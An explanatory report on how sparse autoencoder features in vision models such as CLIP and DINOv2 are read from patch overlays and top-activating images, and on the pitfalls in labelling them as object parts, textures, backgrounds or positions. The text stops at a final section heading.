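# What sparse autoencoder features pick out in images: object parts, textures or background

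## Vision backbones, patches and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. The method was first widely used on language models and then applied to image models. Researchers name an image feature by looking at the pictures, and the places within them, where it is strongest. One feature might fire on dogs' noses and another on brick. These names are guesses, and how they can go wrong depends on how an image model stores a picture.

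In this report, a backbone is a trained image network whose internal activations people study or reuse for other tasks. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, from Meta, was trained on images without captions or labels. The versions of both discussed here are vision transformers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, an older type of architecture.

### How a backbone turns an image into a grid

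A vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares called patches. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector using information from all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The number of vectors stays the same, so each layer outputs one vector per patch, called the patch activation at that layer.

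DINOv2's base-size model uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The model turns each patch's 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values into a vector of 768 numbers, which makes 196,608 numbers per layer for all the patches. It also has five vectors that don't belong to any patch. One is the CLS token (short for "class"), which gathers information about the whole image and is often used for classification. The other four are register tokens, which serve as scratch space. The total is 256 + 1 + 4 = 261 vectors, the count that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Into the Rabbit Hull* for the DINOv2 model they studied. Other models use larger or smaller patches. With 32-pixel patches, the same image has only 49.

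Register tokens were introduced to fix a defect that directly affects heatmaps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in a large DINOv2 model without registers were roughly ten times longer than the rest. These outliers were mostly in uniform background. A linear model could work out an ordinary patch's position from its vector 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. But the outliers held more information about the whole image. Given a single patch vector, a linear classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time with ordinary vectors and 79.1% with outliers. So a patch of blank sky could hold information about the plane next to it and little about the sky. Adding registers removed the outliers. Many backbones in use lack registers, however, and Ro, Choi and Kim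 (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, still find such outliers in the CLIP models they examine.

A convolutional network instead builds its grid by sliding small learned filters over the image, so each output cell depends on a neighbourhood of the layer below. It shrinks the grid in stages while lengthening the vector at each cell. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) takes the output of the last stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a block of 768 × 7 × 7 numbers, and treats it as 49 vectors of 768 numbers each. These 49 cells also count as patches. For a 224-pixel input, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, although it draws on a larger area. The network has no CLS token and classifies the image from the average of the 49 vectors.

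### Why researchers look beyond single neurons

A patch activation has 768 numbers, each of which can be treated as a neuron. Researchers who tried to interpret neurons individually repeatedly found some that responded to several different patterns. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron or feature that responds to only one pattern is called monosemantic.

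The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts appear in the same patch. On this account, interpreting the network means examining these directions, and an SAE is a way to find them.

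Some direct evidence favours features over neurons. In a blind test reported in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters marked 640 visualisations per layer, a random mixture of features and neurons, as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not. Both the authors and 16 outside participants found features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. But superposition, the explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret, is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, and that with ordinary architectural improvements 99 to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron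 contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this view is right, SAEs lose part of their justification, but reading meaning off a heatmap remains difficult because neurons have heatmaps too.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes one patch activation at a time. Call it x, a list of 768 numbers. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one strength per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, with shorter symbols:

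z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of E is the detector for one feature. If a feature's row multiplied with x − b gives 3.1 at some patch, and its offset in c is −2, the feature's strength there is 1.1. A patch that gives only 1.4 gets −0.6, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature does not fire there. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, scaled by the feature's strength.

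The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature, so training favours representations with few active features. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ were zero, the SAE could spread each patch over thousands of features, and if λ were too high, its reconstructions would be poor.

The penalty pulls all strengths towards zero, including those of features that ought to be active. The TopK variant drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists as one advantage that researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. The version in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to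 a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more features than a plain one.

Nobody has settled how large the dictionary or how small k should be. Sharma's SAE has 8,192 features. Fel and colleagues use 32,000, with eight active per vector, and recover over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) expands 768 numbers to 49,152 features and reports that SAEs trained on one CLIP model with a sparsity penalty keep more than 500 features active at each patch. Its TopK SAEs, limited to 64 or 128 active features, still contained polysemantic ones. An SAE therefore reduces the mixing of meanings but may not eliminate it, and two studies of the same backbone can find quite different features.

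### From 256 strengths to a patch overlay

For each image, the SAE gives every feature 256 strengths, one per patch, and most or all of them are zero. These strengths, arranged on the 16 by 16 grid of patches, form the feature's activation map. A patch overlay is this map enlarged so that each cell covers its 14-by-14-pixel patch, then laid over the image as a heatmap or as a mask that hides the inactive patches.

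With eight active features per patch, an image has about 2,048 non-zero strengths out of more than eight million. At most about 2,048 of the 32,000 features can appear in it, and the maps for the rest are blank, so researchers don't interpret a feature from a single image. They search a large dataset for its top-activating examples, the images or patches where it is strongest, and look for what they share.

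The overlay's resemblance to a segmentation of the image is misleading in two ways. First, the SAE encodes each patch separately, regardless of its position in the grid. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patch activations before encoding them produces the same strengths in shuffled order. The training objective does not reward a feature for covering a region, so a map of grass can have holes in the middle of the lawn. Second, a bright cell marks the patch whose vector contains the feature, but attention in the backbone has already mixed information from other patches into that vector. A feature can therefore fire away from the content that causes it, and such a feature is called non-local. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that displays of top-activating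 images work only for spatially localised features and may fail for others.

### What a feature might stand for

When a feature keeps firing on the same sort of region, these are the main candidates:

- An object part, such as a dog's nose or an aircraft's landing gear.
- A whole object. Ro and colleagues note that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the entire animal or may respond mainly to fur, and the label is the same in both cases.
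- A texture or material, such as fur, brick or rippled water, whatever object it belongs to.
- A background region: sky, ground, or everything outside the main object.
- A position in the frame. Some features in the early layers of vision transformers fire on a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image contains.
- A property of the whole scene. Fel and colleagues find features on DINOv2's register tokens that track illumination or motion blur, which have no single place in the picture.

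Published schemes for categorizing features define their categories differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses "object" for a dog, a dog's nose, the sky and the ground, and "background" for the entire area outside the primary object. A count of "object features" under that scheme therefore includes features for the sky and the ground as well as for things and their parts.

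### An invented example: grass below cows

In a made-up example, a feature's top-activating images are all close-up photographs of cattle. In each one, cattle fill the top twelve rows of the 16-by-16 patch grid and grass fills the bottom four. The feature fires on the 64 grass patches and is zero on the other 192.

Most people would label the feature "grass", but the same 64 patches are also the lower part of the frame and the only patches without a cow in a picture that contains cows. Fel and colleagues report features of this last general kind in DINOv2, which fire everywhere except on the target object. Editing the photographs would help distinguish the three readings, but adding more photographs of the same sort would not, since all three readings fit every one of them.

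| Reading | Cows removed, grass painted in | Grass replaced with sand | Image flipped upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Fires on the strip and on the new grass above it | Silent | Fires on the grass, now in the top four rows |
| Lower part of the frame | Fires on the bottom four rows, as before | Fires on the bottom four rows, as before | Fires on the bottom four rows, now covered by cow |
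| Not the cow, but a cow is present | Silent everywhere | Fires on the sand | Fires on the grass, now in the top four rows |

Removing the cows separates all three readings if the editor fills the gap with grass. With some other filling, the first two would give the same map. The sand singles out the grass reading and the flip singles out the position reading, so a pair of edits gives a useful check on an ambiguous result. Real features may also respond to combinations. A feature for "grass near cattle" would stop firing both when the cows are removed and when sand replaces the grass, which matches no row of the table. Sharma does find features that combine an aircraft part with its surroundings. The edits can also mislead, because a backbone that has seen few upside-down cows may not recognize them as cows. The third kind of feature would then be inactive for reasons unrelated to what it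 represents.

The choice of interpretation matters most to someone who wants to know what a model relies on, and perhaps to change it. Suppose a classifier labels these photographs "cow", and the score for "cow" drops when an engineer suppresses the feature by setting it to zero inside the model. If the feature represents grass, the classifier relies on the background and may miss a cow on a beach, so removing the feature could be a sensible repair. If the feature represents the presence of a cow elsewhere in the image, the classifier is using evidence about the animal itself, and removing the feature would discard some valid evidence. If it represents the lower part of the frame, the classifier relies on how photographers compose pictures of cattle, and replacing the grass with sand in the training photographs would not change that.

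## Reading a feature from its top images and patch overlays

Researchers usually begin with each feature's top-activating examples and their overlays, because editing photographs for thousands of features would be slow. Some rank whole images and others rank single patches, and that choice alone can change a feature's label from a texture to a part.

The first public SAEs on CLIP came from blog posts in 2024 and had no patch overlays. *Module saev*, the documentation for Stevens and colleagues' code, lists one of these posts as the first public SAE on a vision transformer. That SAE was trained on the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, so the post could show only whole images. A later post, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, covered all 257 vectors of each image (256 patches and the CLS token) at eight layers, with 65,536 features per layer. Vectors near the edge of the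 frame were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because the main object is usually in the middle.

### PatchSAE: whole images first

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE called PatchSAE on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. The model cuts an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and the SAE has 64 × 768 = 49,152 features. The training images came from ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Their procedure has four steps:

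1. Run every image through CLIP and the SAE, which gives each feature 196 strengths per image.
2. Average the 196 strengths, and keep the images with the highest averages as the feature's reference images.
3. Name the feature from what the reference images share.
4. To see where it fires in a given image, multiply each patch's pixels by the feature's strength there. Silent patches turn black, and the rest show through in proportion to their strength.

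With this method, the paper found features for a dog's nose, yellow flowers, and dogs with black, white and brown coats. One feature responded to the printed word "MILK". In a pair of hen photographs, one feature fired on the hen in both. Others, including one for yellow and one for a net, fired in only one photograph, and the paper attributes these to image style or background.

The paper mainly examined what changes inside CLIP when someone adapts it to a new task by training a few extra input vectors and leaving CLIP's own weights alone. It found that the features mostly stay the same and the model learns new links from them to the classes. In one half of the ImageNet classes, an average of 11.05 features per class ranked high both before and after adaptation, while 0.02 ranked high only before and 0.12 only after. The clearest exception among the 11 datasets was EuroSAT, a set of satellite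 images, where 4.1 new features per class appeared.

Lim and colleagues also checked that the features matter to CLIP's classifications. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing the features most often active for each class then lowered it much further, while removing a similar number of random ones made little difference. The useful features could still describe either the object or its surroundings, because Lim and colleagues chose each class's features by counting active patches across its images. This favours whatever covers a lot of the frame, which could be the sea for a class of ships.

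### Stevens and colleagues: strongest patches first

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP model and of a DINOv2 model, again using ImageNet. For each feature, their code records the 128 patches in the image set where the feature is strongest. It then finds the images those patches came from, discards duplicates and draws a heatmap over each remaining image. A single photo of a wide beach could supply dozens of the 128 patches for a sand feature, so a feature for a large region may have fewer example images than a feature for a small part.

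A user can also start from a photograph and search for features by marking some of its patches, such as the patches covering a bird's wing. The software adds up each feature's activation over those patches, picks the features with the largest totals and shows other images that activate them strongly.

The authors found from these displays that some CLIP features respond to a theme across very different pictures. One fires on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fires on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. They found no DINOv2 feature that covered either theme reliably, and concluded that training on captions leads CLIP to group images by meaning. Such features do not fit the categories of part, texture or background. The patches highlighted for the Brazil feature have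 no shape or surface in common, so the overlay shows only where each picture contains something Brazilian.

### Testing a reading by editing the feature

A label taken from top images is a hypothesis, and Stevens and colleagues test theirs by changing the feature inside the model. They do this in six steps:

1. Encode a patch activation x into strengths z, and rebuild it as x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
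3. Change the strength of the chosen feature, which turns z into z′.
4. Rebuild the activation from z′.
5. Add e back, which gives the edited activation x′.
6. Compare the model's output for x and for x′.

Because the same reconstruction error is added back, x′ = x + D(z′ − z), where D is the decoder matrix. Setting feature i to zero therefore subtracts only its contribution, which is the feature's strength times its column of D. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't affect the comparison.

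The bird examples below use a linear classifier, trained on CLIP, that identifies 200 species with 79.9% accuracy. The scene examples use a linear layer, trained on DINOv2, that assigns a category to every patch.

| Label given to the feature | Output before suppression | Output after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
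| Black "necklace" on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| Sand | Sand | Earth or ground, and water |

Each time, the predicted bird species changes to a similar one without the marking, which is good evidence that the classifier uses the feature as the label suggests. An edit can also show that a label needs correcting. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van from the scene, so "car" was probably too narrow. But the authors picked these examples by hand and don't report how often such edits work across many features.

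They also suppressed the sand feature in every patch and found that the rest of the scene barely changed, which they take as evidence that the features are functionally independent. If suppression means setting the strength to exactly zero, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Patches where the feature was already at zero keep their old activations, so their output could change only through the attention in DINOv2's last layer. Pushing the strength below zero, which their software allows, would alter every patch and be a harder test of independence.

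Neither kind of edit shows which part of the image activated the feature. A "blue feathers" feature could be active on the wing because of the wing's own colour, or because attention brought in information from the head. Suppressing the feature would have the same effect in both cases.

### Ranking by mean or by peak

Suppose a feature fires in two images, each with 256 patches. Its strength is 5 on four patches of image A and 1 on 150 patches of image B, and zero on all the others. The mean is 20/256 = 0.08 for A and 150/256 = 0.59 for B, so ranking by mean puts B first. If the top images all look like B, with more than half of each frame lit, a researcher will probably label the feature a texture or background. Ranking by peak, the strength of the single strongest patch, puts A first, by 5 to 1. Top images like A, each with a small bright spot, suggest an object part.

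Both rules are common. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) says images are typically ranked by the mean, while *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* says the usual practice is to inspect the strongest patches. *Module saev* offers peak, sum over patches or strength on the CLS token, and defaults to peak. The sum ranks images in the same order as the mean when every image has the same number of patches.

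Lim and colleagues describe their own rule in two ways. Their diagram of the procedure uses the mean, but their text scores an image by the number of patches where the feature exceeds 0.2. These can disagree too. Add an image C, with strength 2 on 100 patches, and each rule has a different winner:

| Image | Where the feature fires | Mean | Peak | Patches above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 patches at strength 5 | 0.08 | **5** | 4 |
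| B | 150 patches at strength 1 | 0.59 | 1 | **150** |
| C | 100 patches at strength 2 | **0.78** | 2 | 100 |

Ranking images by mean activation across patches can also make a feature that represents a part look like a texture feature. A dog's nose fills many patches only in a close-up, so the top images for a nose feature will tend to be close-ups, where the nose can be mistaken for wet black texture. Ranking by peak activation avoids this, and the heatmaps still show the full extent of a feature that covers a region. However, a single odd patch, such as an outlier in a CLIP model without register tokens, can put an image at the top.

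The two rules agree when all of a feature's images look like A. Comparing their top rows is therefore a quick check, and if the rows differ, the feature fires in more than one way.

### Threshold, smoothing and colour scale

The region an overlay highlights depends on the chosen cut-off. In a photograph of a dog, for example, a feature might have strength 3 on the nose, 1 on the rest of the face and 0.3 on the body. A mask that keeps every patch above 0.2 would show the whole dog. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would leave the face, and raising it to 2 would leave only the nose. A reader could therefore label the feature "dog", "dog face" or "dog nose" from the same activation map.

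*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compares two kinds of overlay used when asking a language model to name features. One hides every patch where the feature is inactive, which in the dog photograph would leave the body as visible as the nose. The other shows the whole image and colours each patch by how strongly the feature activates. The second preserves more information, but its appearance depends on the colour scale. If the software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, an image where the feature peaks at 0.3 looks as bright as one where it peaks at 3.

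Smoothing a patch overlay hides gaps between active patches. If three patches in a row, each 14 pixels wide, have strengths 4, 0 and 4, drawing them as blocks shows a gap 14 pixels wide. Linear interpolation between the patch centres makes the strength rise gradually on either side of the centre of the middle patch, so with a cut-off of 1 the gap shrinks to 7 pixels. The smoothed outline also looks more precise than the grid allows.

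### Which examples, from which images

A feature that fires in 1% of 1.2 million images fires in 12,000 of them. The 128 strongest patches come from at most 128 images, about 1% of those, and they are the extreme cases. The feature may respond to something else when it fires at ordinary strengths. Even if its top patches all show one class of thing, it may fail to fire on most examples of that class.

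When Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, they found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps, so they rejected the label. Someone who had seen only one of these sets would have missed the mismatch, either accepting the label from the Brazilian pictures or never thinking of Brazil from the lamps. Sampling images from several levels of activation strength, including the middle, makes such mismatches easier to spot.

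A display can also include images where the feature is weakest. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) sets up a benchmark for comparing displays, with 1,000 features and five pairs of test images for each. A language model is given one kind of display and predicts which image in each pair activates the feature more. The four kinds are top images with overlays, those plus the weakest images, those plus reconstructed images in which the feature is turned up or down, and all of these together. Scoring predictions on new images is a stricter test than asking whether a label sounds right.

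The image set limits what a search can find. Lim and colleagues searched other datasets for a feature whose ImageNet examples showed hockey and skating. In flower and pet photographs, the feature activated weakly and its top images had no clear connection to either sport. In food photographs, its top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Every search returns top images, even when the set contains nothing the feature represents, so the activation strengths need to appear next to the images.

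### Label entropy and other summary statistics

Nobody can look closely at 49,152 features, so researchers also compute statistics to decide which ones deserve attention. Label entropy measures how widely a feature's reference images spread over the dataset's classes. For each class c, Lim and colleagues add up the feature's strengths on the reference images of that class and divide by the total over all classes, which gives a share p_c. The entropy is then

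H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy H is 0 if every reference image belongs to one class, and log 10 (about 2.3 with natural logarithms) if the activation strength is split equally among ten classes. In PatchSAE, interpretable features with low entropy tended to represent something specific, such as one class, while those with high entropy tended to represent a shared style. Many features that fired rarely and weakly also had high entropy, but most of these were not interpretable.

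A feature for dogs would have high entropy too, because ImageNet separates dogs into many breeds. The paper therefore adds a second statistic, the standard deviation of the labels. ImageNet's class list follows a hierarchy of meaning, so dog breeds are close together and give a small deviation, while a feature for the colour blue gives a large one because it picks up classes from all over the list.

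Neither statistic uses the location of the active patches. A feature for racing cars and a feature for the tarmac under them could both have an entropy near zero if their reference images were all of racing cars. The same limit applies to "concept coverage", which *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses to measure how often a concept recurs among a feature's top images. One of its features has top images of animals with white throats and black eyes, and recurrence alone doesn't show whether the feature depends on the throat, the eyes or both. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, evaluate how monosemantic features are and use a large user study to align the evaluation with human judgement. But a feature that responds to a single pattern can still be given the wrong name.

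Which features people see also depends on statistics. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, a fuller guide to the same code, recommends features that fire very strongly and fairly infrequently. The default settings in *Module saev* save pictures only for features with a firing rate between one in a million and one in a hundred. A feature for sky or grass could easily exceed that upper limit and never appear in the browser. *From Activation to Intervention* removes features that are stronger on backgrounds before its test begins. Parts and objects will make up a larger share of a collection filtered in these ways than of the full dictionary, so counting the collection's labels would understate how much of the dictionary represents background.

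## What 6,600 hand-labelled features show at each depth

Most of the features described so far come from late layers, and researchers chose many of them as good examples. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Jinyeong Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University instead labelled about 6,600 features, 200 at each of 11 layers in three backbones: CLIP, DINOv2 with register tokens, and a supervised vision transformer (trained on labelled photographs).

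The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer on ImageNet and kept only SAEs that left less than 15% of the activations unexplained, measured as ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖². Without a common standard, a layer might look hard to interpret only because its SAE reconstructed the activations poorly. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features per patch to meet this threshold, although the last two layers needed fewer features.

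### Rating features and neurons blind

Features in the early layers were hard to interpret from whole images, because a feature may fire on a single patch, making the rest of the image irrelevant. Kim and colleagues therefore showed the patches and whole images that activated each feature most strongly, side by side, along with its associated classes. Many early features that had seemed meaningless were easy to interpret from the patches.

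They used these displays in the blind test described earlier, in which features beat neurons at every layer. Raters gave a display 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 for maybe and 0 if they could not. The 16 outside participants were undergraduate and graduate students who knew nothing about this kind of research, and each spent about two hours rating.

The scores measure whether the images in a display seem to share a pattern, not whether the rater has identified the right one. The hypothetical feature for grass below cows would probably score 1 under any of its three interpretations.

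### Eleven categories, none of them for parts

Kim and colleagues then sorted the labelled features into these categories:

| Category | What the patches or images have in common |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle |
| Colour | A consistent colour or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | A recurring texture or repetitive pattern |
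| Object | A concrete, identifiable thing, including a dog, a dog's nose, the sky or the ground |
| Semantic | A consistent high-level idea that may be hard to express in one word |
| Background | The entire area outside the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the frame, whatever the image contains |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual likeness that fits none of the above |
| Polysemantic | Several groups of patches or images, each with a different pattern |
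| Uninterpretable | Nothing identifiable |

Neither parts nor scenes have their own category, so the totals don't show how many features represent parts or surroundings. Background features in the strict sense do appear in all three backbones.

The paper charts the shares by layer but doesn't list percentages. Feature numbers in the supervised model's layer 8 go above 3,000, so the 200 labelled features are at most 7% of that dictionary. If those 200 were a random sample, a category with a 20% share would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a large change between the first layers and the last, but not a difference of a few points between neighbouring layers or between CLIP and DINOv2.

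The labels are also subjective, as the authors acknowledge. They wrote down definitions and cross-checked one another's interpretations, but the descriptions still vary with the image. In their analysis of a hare, they describe one DINOv2 feature in layer 3 as responding to the hare's eye "as either a texture or a distinct shape". In their analysis of a goose, they describe the same feature as the left side of the goose's eye. An annotator could label it as texture, shape or object, depending on which description they had in mind.

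### From colour and lines to objects

In the supervised model, colour and line features are typical of early layers, and object features become more prominent in later ones. CLIP and DINOv2 follow a similar pattern despite their different training.

The architecture doesn't require this order, because attention lets every patch draw on the whole image from the first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested for the same order in *From Colors to Classes*, using neurons instead of SAE features and software instead of human annotators. They examined 768 neurons in each of 12 layers in four backbones: a supervised model, CLIP, DINOv2 and a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The software used CLIP to compare each neuron's top images with 20,000 common English words and chose the best match. They kept neurons whose match was better than the layer average, which left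 roughly 310 to 330 per layer.

Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 neurons were labelled "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, then declined but never disappeared. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers, which also had about twice as many different labels as the early ones. CLIP was unusual in that about a quarter of its labelled neurons in late layers were labelled with activities, such as golf and cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training on captions.

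Two very different methods agree on the order, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of SAEs or of one group's labels. The software gives less information about location because it labels whole images. A neuron labelled "golf" might respond to the player, the club or the grass. The paper also groups plants with elephants, so a neuron for leafy backgrounds would count towards the same total as one for an animal.

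Kim and colleagues used only TopK SAEs, and they expect newer types to give better features. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) is a partial check because its SAEs use a sparsity penalty instead. Those SAEs cover six depths of a 24-layer CLIP model and show a similar order, with position, colour and simple textures early, objects in the middle, and whole scenes late. However, the paper's evidence for this order is example features rather than counts.

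The CLS token develops differently from the patches. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on that token alone at each layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 model. In the early layers, the token held almost no usable information about the image, and a linear classifier couldn't identify the class from it. At layer 24, most active features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven bird species, out of the 59 in the smallest category that contains all seven. At layer 36, each of 90 features covered every class in some larger group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. These class lists don't show whether the warship feature depends on the ships, the sea or both.

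### Why the middle layers were hardest to read

In the blind test, interpretability scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues found that features there often represented something abstract, such as vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet in the distance, or the space between two objects.

Both are places defined by their surroundings. Suppose a feature for gaps fires on the strip of wallpaper between two chairs. It would also fire on the grass between two dogs, but not on the rest of the wall. In the chair picture, the overlay shows wallpaper, so "wallpaper" is the obvious label. To see that the feature marks gaps, an annotator has to compare several pictures and notice the arrangement rather than what fills the highlighted patches. That takes more effort than recognizing green or a dog's nose.

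Poor reconstruction is a less likely explanation for the dip, because every SAE had to meet the same 15% limit. The number of labelled neurons in the neuron study can't confirm or rule out the dip, because each layer's cut-off was that layer's own average. A similar number of neurons would pass even if the labels were worse in the middle layers.

### Corners and foreheads

One feature in the supervised model's earliest layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid. It doesn't fire when the corner straddles two patches, because each patch then contains only a fragment, often just a straight edge, and the patches' vectors have had little chance to combine this early in the network.

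The effect could be large. Suppose the feature needs the corner point and the next four pixels of each arm to be inside one 16-pixel patch. The point can then be at 12 of the 16 positions across and 12 of the 16 down, so a randomly placed corner qualifies 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. The other 44% would never appear among the top patches, and someone looking only at those patches would conclude that the feature detects corners in general. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels and running it again would reveal the positions where the feature misses a corner.

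By layer 5, a feature of the same model fires on the foreheads of various animals, even though they look quite different. This is good evidence that the feature represents an object part, since it can't represent a single species or kind of coat if it fires on several of each. It also can't depend only on the pixels of its own patch, because forehead fur may look the same as fur from the animal's back. The information that the patch is at the top of a face has to come from the surrounding patches, through attention.

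### Curve detectors, and the gaps in InceptionV1

A feature that fires on the rim of a cup in a photograph might represent the curve, the cup or the shine on the glaze. Kim and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by drawing artificial images with a curve in each patch, at various angles and degrees of bend. For each angle, they recorded the feature's highest strength on any patch of any image. In the second layer of the supervised model, each curve detector responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle. Because the recorded value is a maximum, the test shows that a curve at the right angle is enough to activate the feature, but not that other patterns fail to activate it.

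The idea for this test came from work on InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Cammarata and colleagues had catalogued its curve-detecting neurons in 2020, but the set had gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network and found features that closely matched the known neurons, as well as features that filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different directions split mainly into three features, one for each direction and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the feature for both directions became weaker and the single-direction features became stronger, which suggests that the combined feature was at least partly an artefact of the SAE's settings. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not a systematic survey.

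Kim and colleagues also traced how curve detectors form. They estimated how much an earlier feature u contributes to an output m through a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the earlier feature's median strength across the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and m rises by 2 for each unit of d, the link scores 3. The features joined by the strongest links form what they call a circuit. For a layer-3 feature that responds to the upper half of a curve, the circuit begins with colour contrasts, which combine into a line detector, then a curve detector, and finally the more complex curve. Earlier researchers had found the same sequence among InceptionV1's neurons, so two very different architectures seem to build curves in much the same way.

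### Position detectors

To find features that respond to a place in the frame, Kim and colleagues measured how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature fires there:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the feature fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A feature counted as a position detector if its score, I, exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a feature that always fires along the bottom row of a 14 × 14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26, while one that fires equally often at every position scores 0.

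The score records where a feature fires across the dataset, but not whether position causes it to fire. Ground, for example, usually lies in the lower half of a photograph, so a ground feature that fired on 50% of patches there and 10% in the upper half would score 0.10 and pass as a position detector. A ground feature that fired less often, on 5% and 0.5% of patches, would score only 0.01. The paper reports a clear separation between position detectors and other features, and similar results over a range of cut-offs, so borderline cases are probably few. Flipped photographs or plain grey images would test more directly whether a feature responds to position.

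In the early layers, position features mark particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the entire grid. Their maps become more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes positional information between patches. Some later features combine position with content, such as one in layer 3 of the supervised model that fires on the left side of an object. In that feature's circuit, narrow position detectors in layer 0 feed a broader one in layer 1, which contributes to the final feature along with others. The explanation is incomplete because part of the contribution comes from an error term, the portion of an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

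A heatmap for such a feature could easily mislead. If the top images all show dogs facing left, the heatmap falls on their heads and the feature looks like a detector for dogs' faces. A dog facing right would test this, since the heatmap should move to its tail if the feature tracks position. CLIP has a feature for background at the bottom of the frame, which takes input from a bottom-of-frame detector and an object detector. DINOv2 has one for background at both the top and the bottom. An annotator with a limited set of photographs could mistake either for a grass or floor feature.

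### Telling a texture from the object it covers

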